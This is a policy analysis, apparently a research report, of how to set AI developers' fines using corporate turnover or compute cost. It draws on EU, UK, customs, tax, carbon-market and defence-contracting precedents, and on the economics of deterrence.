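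EU law sets the maximum fine as a share of the combined turnover of an "undertaking", which means an economic unit, regardless of which legal companies it consists of. A parent company and its subsidiary belong to the same undertaking if the parent has decisive influence over how the subsidiary behaves in the market. The parent's turnover then counts towards the maximum fine even if only the subsidiary broke the law.

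Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a regulator can presume that a parent company has decisive influence over a subsidiary if it owns all or nearly all of it, directly or through other companies. The parent then has to produce evidence to the contrary. If the parent owns a smaller stake, the regulator has to show that the parent could exercise decisive influence and did.

The ILVA case tested this rule for data protection. ILVA, a Danish furniture retailer in the Lars Larsen Group, faced charges over its handling of data on 350,000 customers. The prosecutor asked for a fine of 1.5 million Danish kroner based on the group's turnover, but the lower court fined ILVA 100,000 kroner based on its own turnover alone, according to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*. A higher Danish court then asked the EU's Court of Justice which turnover to use.

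In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the undertaking's turnover determines the maximum fine. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the "undertaking"*, the Court also ruled that whoever sets the actual fine must consider the undertaking when assessing what the company can afford, so that the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The ruling doesn't require the fine to rise in proportion to the group's turnover, so a small subsidiary of a large group could still receive a small fine for a minor violation.

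Under this rule, AI developers with the same compute costs could face very different maximum fines depending on who owns them. Suppose a laboratory earns €100 million a year and a technology company with a turnover of €200 billion owns all of it. The GDPR maximum for a serious violation would be €8 billion unless the parent could rebut the presumption of decisive influence. If the technology company owned 30% of the laboratory and otherwise only supplied its chips, the regulator would have to prove decisive influence, and if it failed, the maximum would be €20 million.

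A regulator can also make the parent company jointly responsible for paying. Otherwise a group could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets and let it go bankrupt when fined.

### How Ofcom defines and collects revenue

The UK's Online Safety Act allows Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, to fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its "qualifying worldwide revenue", whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) explains that the Act left Ofcom to define this term, and that the same definition generally has to be used for both the maximum fines and the yearly fees that pay for regulation.

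Ofcom chose to count only the worldwide revenue from the regulated parts of a company's services. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), these are the parts where people may encounter content from other users, search results or pornography published by the service. A company that runs both a social network and a hardware business would count the social network's revenue from every country but generally leave out the hardware sales.

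Ofcom began consulting on these fees in October 2024, published its decisions in June 2025 and its detailed guidance that November, and sent the first invoices in October 2026. The fees apply to companies with at least £250 million in qualifying revenue, of which at least £10 million comes from UK users. Ofcom divides its costs by the total qualifying revenue of these companies and charges each one that percentage of its qualifying revenue.

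Each company calculates its own figure and has to send evidence for it. Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) lists what this should normally include:

- a spreadsheet of the calculation and a commentary on the main assumptions
- the source of the revenue data and an explanation of any differences from the published accounts
- the method used to divide shared revenue, and why the company preferred it to the alternatives
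- a senior manager's declaration that the evidence is accurate and complete.

More than 40 companies filed for the first year. Ofcom sent some of them formal requests for more information because they had left out recommended evidence or had not explained why they departed from the guidance. It has since reminded companies to explain any large revenue streams they omit and not to subtract amounts they normally treat as costs. Ofcom can take enforcement action against companies that don't meet their obligations.

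Dividing shared revenue is probably the hardest part. Ofcom requires a "just and reasonable" method and suggests asking whether the company would have earned the money without the regulated part of the service. Suppose a website with its own articles and a discussion forum earns £600 million from advertising. The forum accounts for 30% of visitors' time but 50% of page views. Dividing by time gives £180 million in qualifying revenue, so the company pays no fee and its maximum fine is £18 million. Dividing by page views gives £300 million, so it pays the fee and its maximum fine is £30 million.

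An AI developer would have the same difficulty dividing the cost of experiments or shared chips between models. Ofcom starts from a total in the company's accounts and can ask for a reconciliation, but New York's first RAISE Act draft did not require developers to submit a calculation or supporting records with their yearly figure.

Using one revenue figure for both fees and fines gives companies a reason to understate it every year, even if they never expect a fine. But it also means Ofcom receives and checks the figure before any dispute about a violation, and a company would find it awkward to argue for a much lower one later.

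Meta has challenged the definition in the High Court in London. It argues that Ofcom exceeded its powers by using worldwide revenue, and that fees and fines should reflect the regulated services in the countries where they operate (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court*). It also objects to how Ofcom calculates the maximum fine when services with the same owner are jointly liable. Meta's lawyer told the court in October 2026 that the company could pay most of Ofcom's costs, even though the Act covers many other services.

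Meta's worldwide revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, according to the children's rights group 5Rights, which supports Ofcom in the case. If all of that revenue qualified, the maximum fine would be more than $20 billion. Ofcom replies that it followed a plain reading of the Act and that its rules set the maximum fine, not the fine it would impose. InternetUA's *Meta, TikTok та X програли суд проти британського регулятора* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the court had not ruled by November 1, 2026.

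The case shows that the definition of a base can end up in court even when the base is well audited. Legislators could avoid some of these disputes by writing the definition into the law, including which countries, services and affiliates count.

### The case against revenue, and the replies

The best-known economic criticism of revenue-based fines is *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, by Vasiliki Bageri, Yannis Katsoulacos and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2013). It argues that fines should depend on the profit from breaking the law, because fines based on revenue can raise prices, fall unevenly across companies and favour those that sell only one product.

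The effect on prices is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a cartel can sell 100 − *p* units at a price of *p* euros, and each unit costs €60 to make. Without any fine, its most profitable price is €80. Now suppose the fine is half of the cartel's revenue and the detection probability is 20%, so the expected fine is 10% of revenue. The cartel's expected profit is:

(*p* − 60) × (100 − *p*) − 0.1 × *p* × (100 − *p*)

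The cartel's profit after the expected fine is highest at a price of about €83.33. Raising the price reduces its sales and revenue, but also its production costs and expected fine. If the fine doesn't stop the cartel, customers pay more than they would without the fine. An expected fine of 10% of *profit* would leave the best price at €80, because the price that maximizes profit also maximizes 90% of it.

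This effect grows with production costs. If each unit cost €10 instead of €60, the same expected fine would raise the price only from €55 to about €55.56. The effect would therefore be small for software that costs almost nothing to copy, but somewhat larger for AI services, which use computing power every time they answer a question.

A revenue-based fine also takes a much larger share of profit from a company with low margins. For a company with €100 million in annual revenue, a €10 million fine equals more than three years of profit if it is a wholesaler with a 3% margin, but only three months of profit if it is a software company with a 40% margin. A company that resells another developer's AI model might also have low margins, because it passes most of its revenue on to the developer.

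The third criticism is that caps based on total turnover favour specialised companies. In the cartel example above, the company with a turnover of €800 million paid €80 million, while the diversified company paid €120 million for the same conduct. A company that expects to take part in a cartel would therefore have a reason to stay specialised. The problem may be smaller for fines like those on Apple and Meta, which were far below the cap.

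Supporters of revenue-based fines can reply that revenue is much easier to establish than illegal profit. Calculating a cartel's profit requires estimating what prices would have been without it. Bageri and colleagues respond that economists already make such estimates when courts award damages. That is a fair point for cartels, but it is harder to apply to a developer that skipped a safety test. The developer's gain might be a few months' head start on a competitor, and its accounts wouldn't show what that was worth.

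Revenue is also hard to hide. Auditors check the total, customers have records of what they paid, and a company that wants to impress investors has a reason not to underreport. Large groups usually publish consolidated accounts, which combine the revenue of the parent and its subsidiaries, and the European Data Protection Board tells regulators to take revenue figures from these where they exist. Fewer outsiders can confirm how much compute a developer used, especially when it owns its chips.

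Companies still have some choice in how they record revenue. If customers pay €100 million for an AI service through a cloud company that keeps €20 million, the developer might record either €100 million or €80 million, depending on its contracts and the accounting rules. Ofcom requires companies to use the same treatment as in their financial statements, so a company that wanted a lower penalty base would also have to report lower revenue to its investors.

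Compute-based fines would also create distortions. A developer that expected to break the rules would treat the expected fine as an extra charge on compute. If the fine were 10% of compute cost and the chance of detection were 20%, that charge would be 2% of compute cost, which is well within the normal variation in chip prices and probably too small to change how anyone trains a model. The uneven effect on companies with different profits is likely to matter more. A compute-based fine would take a larger share of profit from a developer that trains expensive models and earns little from them, much as a revenue-based fine takes a larger share from a low-margin wholesaler.

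A law can also require developers to report their training compute without basing fines on it, as the EU's AI Act does. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government and report the compute used to train them. Developers that failed to comply would pay a fine set as a percentage of their annual turnover.

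## What happens when a fine depends on a cost or quantity the firm declares?

Governments collect large sums based on figures that companies calculate themselves, such as the value of an imported machine or the carbon dioxide emitted by a factory boiler. Compute cost resembles these figures more than it resembles audited revenue. The company knows the figure first and can gain from misstating it, and outsiders may have no other record to check it against. US customs and tax law, the EU carbon market and US defence contracting all deal with this problem, partly by penalising the false figure itself.

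### Undervalued imports

An importer declares what its goods are worth and pays duty as a percentage of that value. US Customs and Border Protection can investigate the declaration. The US Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* bans material false statements about imports, even if the government loses no duty, and sets a maximum penalty that depends on how much the importer was to blame.

Suppose a company buys machines abroad for $10 million but declares $6 million. At a 10% duty, it pays $600,000 instead of $1 million. The machines would sell for $13 million in the US, which the law calls their domestic value. Great Lakes Customs Law's *The 19 USC 1592 Penalty Calculator* distinguishes this from the dutiable value, which is generally the price the importer actually paid.

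| Cause of the false value | Limit | Maximum penalty | Maximum after early disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 2 times the lost duty | $800,000 | Interest on $400,000 |
| Gross negligence | 4 times the lost duty | $1.6 million | Interest on $400,000 |
| Fraud | Domestic value | $13 million | $400,000 |

The importer also has to pay the missing $400,000 in duty in every case. The last column applies if the importer pays that duty and reports the violation before a formal investigation begins, or without knowing that one has begun.

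A careless importer's maximum penalty grows with the size of the error. If the company had declared $8 million, the lost duty would have been $200,000 and the maximum penalty for negligence $400,000. Under New York's first RAISE Act draft, by contrast, a larger understatement would have lowered the maximum.

Customs law also penalizes false values that cost the government nothing. If the machines were duty-free, twice the lost duty would be zero, so the limit would instead be 20% of dutiable value for negligence and 40% for gross negligence. The maximums would then be $2 million and $4 million, higher than if duty were owed. A false compute figure would usually resemble a false value for duty-free goods, because it doesn't affect any payment until the developer breaks a safety rule. Under a customs-style limit of 20%, a developer that carelessly reported $140 million for a $200 million training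 run could owe up to $40 million without having broken any other rule.

The burden of proof also depends on the accusation. For negligence, the government must prove that the statement was false, and the importer must then prove that it took reasonable care. For fraud, the government needs "clear and convincing" evidence. A developer's chip-hour records might easily show that its figure was wrong without showing whether anyone intended the error, so the lower penalties would probably matter most.

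Customs officers can check a declared price against the seller's invoice and the bank's record of the payment. These records are less useful when the buyer and seller belong to the same corporate group, because the group can put almost any price on the invoice.

### Prices between affiliates

Tax authorities have the same problem with transfer prices, the prices that affiliates charge each other. A US company can reduce its taxable profit by overpaying an affiliate in a low-tax country. The law requires the company to use the price that independent companies would have agreed on, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can recalculate the tax if it disputes the company's price.

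According to PolicyRisk's *§6662 Imposition of Accuracy-related Penalty on Underpayments*, Section 6662 of the tax code adds a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax for carelessness and large valuation errors. Under the text reproduced by Tax Notes, a company can owe the penalty for a valuation error if it claims that property is worth at least 150% of the correct value, or if a price between affiliates is at least double or at most half the correct one. It can also owe the penalty if the IRS's total correction to such prices for the year exceeds $5 million or 10% of the company's gross receipts, whichever is less.

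Suppose a profitable US developer pays an affiliate $60 million for chip time that an independent provider would have sold for $50 million. The price is only 20% too high, but the $10 million correction exceeds the $5 million limit. At a tax rate of 21%, the developer has underpaid its tax by $2.1 million and owes a penalty of 20% of that amount, or $420,000. The penalty rate rises to 40% for "gross" misstatements.

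These thresholds leave room for honest disagreement about a price, and compute estimates need some room too. Companies can also protect themselves by choosing a reasonable pricing method and documenting it before they file their tax return. A company that meets the detailed requirements of the IRS's *Treas. Reg. § 1.6662–6* (2002) counts as having acted in good faith. In 2022, a US appeals court rejected 40% penalties against a multinational that had agreed its pricing method with the IRS in advance and had corrected its own inadvertent errors, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Inadvertent Taxpayer Errors Not Grounds for IRS to Cancel Transfer Pricing Agreements* (2022). A developer and a regulator could similarly agree, before training starts, on how to count compute.

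According to an IRS training guide, *Calculating the Net Adjustment Penalty for a Substantial Valuation Misstatement*, the accuracy penalty applies only if a return has been filed. Tax law has other penalties for companies that don't file, but New York's first draft had no workable fine for that case.

Tax and customs law also partly offset each other's incentives to misreport. An importer that buys from an affiliate generally can't claim a higher cost on its tax return than the value it declared to customs, so a low declaration saves duty but raises taxable profit. Developers also deduct compute spending from their profits, which gives them a reason not to understate the total. But a tax return doesn't show how much they spent on each model, so they could still shift reported costs from one model to another.

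### Tonnes of carbon

In the EU carbon market, factories and power stations must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Each operator calculates its own yearly emissions, largely from the fuel it burns, and hires an accredited verifier to check the report. An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays €100 for each tonne not covered and still has to surrender the missing allowances.

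The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the limits of this penalty in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Nordzucker AG* (2015). Nordzucker, a German sugar company, reported emissions of 40,288 tonnes for 2005, leaving out 2,673 tonnes from steam used to dry beet pulp for animal feed. A German ministry had told the industry that drying facilities were outside the scheme, but that boilers connected to a refinery were generally inside it. The verifier approved the report, and Nordzucker surrendered 40,288 allowances.

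Germany's emissions authority later found the omission. Nordzucker corrected its report and surrendered the missing allowances, but the authority still fined it €106,920, or €40 a tonne, the lower rate for the scheme's first three years. The Court ruled that the automatic penalty did not apply, because Nordzucker had surrendered as many allowances as its verified report required. A company acting in good faith could not predict what a later inspection would find. Member states must have separate penalties for incorrect reports, and these must consider whether the company was honest.

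The dispute was about which emissions counted, and developers could similarly dispute whether failed runs or experiments count. If a law based fines on a compute figure that an auditor had approved, a developer could reasonably argue that it should not be fined automatically for the auditor's mistake. The regulator would then need a separate penalty for false reports, and would have to show that the developer had been careless or dishonest.

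### Defence contractors' costs

Defence contractors can gain by overstating their costs. When the Pentagon has only one possible supplier, it has no competing bids, so it negotiates from the supplier's own costs. A 1962 law, originally called the Truth in Negotiations Act, requires the supplier to disclose its cost data and certify that they are accurate. The requirement now generally applies to contracts above $10 million, up from $2.5 million for those signed by June 30, 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). Every model covered by California's SB 1047 would have cost more than $10 million to train or fine-tune.

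The Pentagon can examine the contractor's records to check the data. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a contractor that was overpaid because of false data must accept a lower contract price and pay interest on the overpayment. If it knew the data were false, it also owes an additional amount equal to the overpayment. A contractor that refuses to sign the certificate is still liable.

Suppose a contractor declares that a component will cost $50 million when it already has a supplier's quote for $40 million. A court will presume that the error raised the contract price by the full $10 million, although the contractor can try to disprove this. The contractor would have to return the $10 million, pay another $10 million if it knew about the quote, and add interest. Under the False Claims Act, the government could instead seek three times its loss, plus a fixed penalty for each false claim.

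Mondaq's *Government Contracts Cost and Pricing* calls these calculations speculative because they depend on the price the two sides would have agreed on if they had had accurate data. A compute-based fine avoids this problem because a court can calculate the correct maximum once it knows the true compute cost.

Audit rights don't guarantee quick detection. In 2024, the missile maker Raytheon agreed to pay $428 million because it had knowingly failed to provide truthful cost data on many contracts between 2009 and 2020 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing*). The settlement also resolved a lawsuit by a former employee, who received $4.2 million. In a related criminal case about two contracts, Raytheon admitted to fraud that had cost the Pentagon $111 million and agreed to repay that amount plus a $147 million penalty.

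The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The engineers who run a large training job would probably notice if their employer reported only half the chip-hours the job used. But the Act concerns money claimed from the federal government or owed to it, so a state law on compute would probably need its own reward for whistleblowers.

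### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

It is usually hard to tell how often declared figures are false, because nobody measures the true ones. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) obtained both the declared and the true pollution figures for plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and reported the plant's pollution to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing the work properly, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

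The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories. Roughly half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
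- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of their readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

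The changes reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. This suggests that the rules caused the difference, rather than the hiring of more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The reduction came mainly from lower water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator rarely issued a closure warning or cut off a plant's electricity for a small violation, but often did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Plants just over the limit therefore had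 little reason to clean up, even when auditors reported their pollution accurately.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the benefits might fade over a longer period, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

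Researchers once reported that, in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. Gujarat later became an exception when it introduced software in 2015 that assigns auditors at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. California's SB 1047 and the first draft of New York's bill both left developers to hire their own auditors.

Some of Gujarat's changes would be easy to copy for compute. For example, a state could choose the auditors itself and pay them from a fee charged to developers. Repeating the measurements would be harder. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and take another sample, but nobody can measure a finished training run again without repeating it. A second auditor would have to work from records, most of them created by the developer.

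### Volkswagen's test software

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official laboratory tests because their software detected when a test was under way, using signals such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during tests. Choosing an independent laboratory would have made no difference, because the software would have detected the test there too.

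In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University tested cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat the laboratory tests, after US regulators threatened not to approve its new models.

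The false readings could not reduce the maximum fine, because it depended on the number of cars, which appeared in sales and registration records that the software could not affect. US law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 per car, and Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the US, so the maximum was about $22 billion. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil settlements of $1.5 billion. The civil settlements partly concerned customs fraud, because the company had falsely told customs that the cars met environmental rules.

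A compute-based fine would be more vulnerable to misreporting, because the developer's own software records which chips worked on which model and for how long. If the developer labelled part of a training run as an experiment, an independent auditor who relied on those labels would calculate too low a base, and the maximum fine would fall. The auditor would need a source of data that the developer doesn't control, like the portable instruments in the Volkswagen case. For rented chips, the cloud provider's bills could be that source.

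### Which safeguards does compute have?

The customs, tax, carbon and contracting systems all use records that companies keep for other reasons, and all have a separate penalty for false figures. Each also has a government checker that the company doesn't choose, although in the carbon market the operator's own verifier checks the figures first. The table compares these systems with three AI laws and bills.

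| System | Records kept for other purposes | Penalty for a false figure | Checker the company does not choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US customs | Invoices, bank payments | Up to the goods' domestic value | Customs officers |
| US transfer pricing | Contracts, group accounts | 20% or 40% of the unpaid tax | IRS examiners |
| EU carbon market | Fuel bills | Set by each member state | National authority |
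| US defence contracts | Supplier quotes, payroll | The overpayment again, or triple damages | Pentagon auditors |
| California SB 1047 | Cloud bills, chip logs | None specific to compute cost, which developers did not have to file | None before a court case |
| New York RAISE Act, first text | Cloud bills, chip logs | Up to 5% or 15% of the reported total | None before a court case |
| EU AI Act | Cloud bills, chip logs | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

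Training compute meets the first safeguard fairly well. Developers track chip use because chips are expensive and teams compete for them, and cloud providers keep records for billing. These records are better evidence of total spending than of the cost of one model, so New York's combined total would have been easier to check than California's cost per model.

The other two safeguards depend on how legislators write the law. The EU's AI Act already has both, even though it uses compute only as a threshold for deciding which models it covers. A state could add a penalty based on the true compute cost, as customs law does with the value of goods, and give a public agency the right to inspect the records. Checking should also be easier than in Gujarat, where engineers could repeat only a fifth of the readings. Few developers train models this large, so an agency could probably check every figure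 they report.

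## How large must a compute-based fine be to deter?

A fine based on a model's compute cost won't deter developers if the rate is too low, even if everyone agrees on the cost. To deter a developer that weighs only money, the fine has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule divided by the chance of being caught. If skipping safety tests is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the required fine can be more than the whole cost of training the model. California's bill would have allowed a fine of at most 10% of the compute cost for a first violation.

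### The break-even fine

The usual starting point is an essay by the economist Gary Becker, first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from using their time and money in other ways. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this becomes a short calculation. Let *g* be the gain from breaking a rule, *p* the detection probability and *F* the fine. The company keeps the gain either way and pays the fine with probability *p*, so on average it makes *g* − *pF*. Breaking the rule loses money if:

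*p* × *F* > *g*, which means *F* > *g* / *p*

If the fine is a rate *s* multiplied by compute cost *C*, the rate has to satisfy:

*s* > *g* / (*p* × *C*)

Suppose a developer spends $500 million on compute for a new model, and the law requires two months of safety testing before release. By skipping the tests, the developer can release the model two months early and gain $300 million. The state has a 30% chance of finding out and imposing a fine. The break-even fine is $300 million divided by 0.3, or $1 billion, which is 200% of the compute cost. If the state also confiscated the gain, the break-even fine would be $700 million, because a developer that was caught would still lose $1 billion in total.

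A gain of $300 million is plausible for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or more than $11 billion every two months. An early release that raised sales by 3% over two months would bring in about $340 million, although the extra profit would be smaller. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced models, lists skimping on safety because of intense competition as one of the factors that make large-scale harm from AI more likely.

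The 30% detection probability is an assumption. The table shows the break-even rate for other probabilities and gains, with compute cost still at $500 million.

| Gain from the violation | 10% chance of detection | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 10% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1% |
| $50 million | 100% | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| $300 million | 600% | 200% | 100% | 60% |

A 10% fine could deter a developer from skipping a safety plan to save $5 million if the chance of detection was above 10%. It could not deter the developer from skipping the tests, even if the state caught every violation.

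In this formula, doubling the detection probability has the same effect as doubling the fine. Becker notes that people with experience of the courts tend to think the probability matters more. Raising the probability also costs more, because the state has to pay for inspectors, while a legislature can increase a fine at almost no cost.

### Basing the fine on gain or on harm

The break-even fine makes a violation unprofitable, regardless of how much harm it does. Economists often recommend a different amount, the harm divided by the detection probability. The expected fine then equals the harm, so a company breaks the rule only if it gains more than everyone else loses. If skipping the tests causes $3 billion of harm on average, the harm-based fine in the example is $10 billion, ten times the break-even fine.

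Underestimates also undermine a gain-based fine more easily than a harm-based one. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives the example of an act that gains someone $1,000. If a court estimates the gain at $950 and takes only that much, the person keeps $50, even if the act did $200,000 of harm. The same 5% error in the AI example would lower the fine from $1 billion to $950 million, and the developer would make an average of $15 million by skipping the tests. With a harm-based fine, the regulator could underestimate the $3 billion of harm by almost 90% before skipping the tests became profitable.

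Polinsky and Shavell also calculate the effect of measurement errors for a hypothetical population of a million people, whose gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. Errors of up to $1 in measuring both reduce the total benefit to society by 32% if liability depends on gain, but by less than 1% if it depends on harm. When the errors in measuring harm are as large as $25, the reduction is still only 4% under harm-based liability, compared with 35% under gain-based liability.

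These losses are so large partly because the gain-based payment equals the estimated gain, with no margin for error. A regulator that doubled the break-even fine could underestimate the gain by nearly half and still deter the violation. Harm is also hard to estimate when a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong.

A developer's compute cost doesn't measure how much it gains from a violation or how much harm the violation does. Suppose two developers each spend $500 million on compute. One has many customers and would gain $300 million from an early release, while the other has few and would gain $30 million. At a 30% chance of detection, the expected fine would equal the gain if the fine were 200% of compute cost for the first developer and 20% for the second. Any single rate would be too low for the first or far higher than necessary for the second.

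### The example under existing and proposed rules

The next table applies four of the rules from earlier sections to the developer that gains $300 million, assuming a turnover of $20 billion and the maximum fine under each law. The last row shows the break-even rate for comparison.

| Rule | Fine | Expected fine | Share of the gain | Expected fine if the declared base is 40% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
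| 10% of compute cost | $50 million | $15 million | 5% | $9 million |
| 3% of turnover | $600 million | $180 million | 60% | $108 million |
| Flat $1 million | $1 million | $0.3 million | 0.1% | $0.3 million |
| $1 million a day for 60 days | $60 million | $18 million | 6% | $18 million |
| 200% of compute cost | $1 billion | $300 million | 100% | $180 million |

None of the four rules would deter this developer. The turnover rule would do so if the chance of detection were above 50%. The other three would fail even if detection were certain, because each fine is smaller than the gain.

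Actual fines would probably be lower than these. The EU's fines on Google and TikTok in 2025 were each about 9% of the cap. At 9% of its maximum, the turnover-based fine would be $54 million. The expected fine would then be about $16 million, roughly the same as the expected fine under the compute-based rule at its maximum.

The developer gains $5 million for each day of testing it skips, so at a 30% chance of detection, a daily fine would have to exceed about $16.7 million to deter it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set a maximum fine of $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order to restrict a dangerous model. That might be enough, because the government would almost certainly notice if a developer kept selling a model it had been ordered to withdraw. If detection were certain, any fine above $5 million a day would outweigh this developer's gain.

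The last column assumes the declared base is 40% too low. At a 10% rate, the error reduces the expected fine by only $6 million, and the developer could already expect to gain $285 million by breaking the rule. At a 200% rate, the same error reduces the expected fine by $120 million, and skipping the tests becomes profitable. The rate would have to rise to 333% to offset the error. Accurate measurement therefore matters most at rates high enough to deter, which also give developers the most to gain from under-reporting.

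If reported turnover were 40% too low, the turnover-based fine would shrink by the same proportion, but audited accounts make such a large error much less likely. The flat and daily fines would not change.

### When a developer cannot pay

A company cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on running it safely.

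For a developer with assets *A*, including anything it gained from the violation, the condition for deterrence becomes:

*p* × (the smaller of *F* and *A*) > *g*

In the example, the developer needs more than $1 billion in assets for any fine to deter it. Suppose a start-up raised $600 million, spent $500 million of it on training, and gained $300 million by skipping the tests. It then has $400 million, so with a 30% chance of detection its expected fine can't exceed $120 million, whether the law sets the rate at 80% or 800% of compute cost. To deter it, the state would have to raise the chance of detection above 75%. A compute-based fine is especially likely to run into this limit because it is based on money the developer has already spent.

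A $1 billion fine could be small relative to the funds available to the largest developers. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, so the fine would have used less than 1% of that amount.

Shavell finds that limited assets matter less when a company owes nothing if it has taken proper care, because care then removes its whole liability as well as making an accident less likely. A fine for skipping required tests works the same way. A developer with $1.5 billion in assets would run the tests to avoid a $1 billion fine, even though it couldn't pay for the $3 billion of harm that skipping them causes on average.

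There are several ways to reach companies with too few assets, and each has a drawback:

- **Compulsory insurance** makes a company pay in advance for the risks it creates. It works well if insurers can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. If they can't, it may make the company less careful, because the insurer will pay for the damage. Courts may also refuse to enforce insurance against deliberate violations.
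- **Minimum assets** ensure that a company can pay, but can exclude companies that would be worth having. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would keep out some owners who would willingly pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, repeats this warning.
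- **Liability for owners** gives a parent company a reason to control its subsidiary, as the EU's rules on turnover do. It helps only if the owner has assets and some influence over what the subsidiary does.
- **Direct regulation** requires safety measures before an activity begins, so it doesn't depend on collecting money afterwards. The regulator has to know which measures to require. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers should need permission before they train a model above a compute threshold, and again before they release it.

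Criminal penalties can also deter managers of a company with no money, although imprisonment is expensive for society.

### Small and large violations

If a small violation carries the same fine as a large one, a developer that has decided to break the rules might as well commit the large one. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 and so may as well take $5,000. Penalties therefore have to rise with the seriousness of the offence, a principle known as marginal deterrence.

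Suppose the developer in the example could gain $20 million by skipping one test or $300 million by skipping them all. Under a fine of 10% of compute cost, the expected fine would be $15 million in both cases. The developer would net $5 million on average by skipping one test and $285 million by skipping them all, so the fine would give it no reason to run the remaining tests.

Basing the fine on compute cost doesn't make it larger for more serious violations, because that cost depends on the size of the model and is the same for every violation involving it. A court could impose a lower percentage for a minor violation, as California's bill allowed, but then the fine for skipping one test would have to be less than $50 million, which makes it easier to ignore. A high maximum leaves more room to vary fines by severity. A daily fine rises automatically as a violation continues, but a serious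 act committed in a single day would still count as one day.

Detection can also provide some marginal deterrence. Stigler notes that the state pursues serious offenders more tenaciously, which raises their chance of being caught. More employees would probably notice if a developer skipped two months of testing than if it skipped one test. If the extra witnesses raised the chance of detection from 10% to 30%, the expected fine would triple with no change in the fine itself.

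Large fines can make hiding a violation more profitable. If deleting records would reduce the chance of detection from 30% to 10%, it would save the developer an average of $200 million when the fine is $1 billion, but only $10 million when the fine is $50 million. A law with a large fine therefore also needs a large penalty for destroying evidence.

### Harms larger than the training budget

An AI system could cause far more damage than it cost to train. Suppose the $3 billion of average harm in the example comes from a 10% chance of a disaster that does $30 billion of damage. If the state can impose a fine only after a disaster, but always identifies the developer responsible, the detection probability is effectively 10%. The fine needed to offset the $300 million gain rises from $1 billion to $3 billion, or 600% of compute cost. A fine based on the harm would be $30 billion, or 6,000%.

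This is a serious weakness in the final version of California's Senate Bill 1047, which allowed compute-based fines only after harm or an imminent threat. A 10% fine imposed only after a disaster would have cost this developer an average of $5 million. Damages could have been much larger, but the state could have collected only what the developer could pay.

Punishing the violation itself, rather than a disaster that follows, makes a developer's limited assets less of a problem. Suppose a developer with $2 billion gains $300 million by skipping the tests. It could pay a $1 billion fine for the violation, so a 30% chance of that fine would offset the gain. If the state could act only after a disaster, and the chance of a disaster were 10%, even taking everything the developer had would mean an average loss of only $200 million. If the chance were 1%, the fine would have to be at least $30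 billion to offset the gain.

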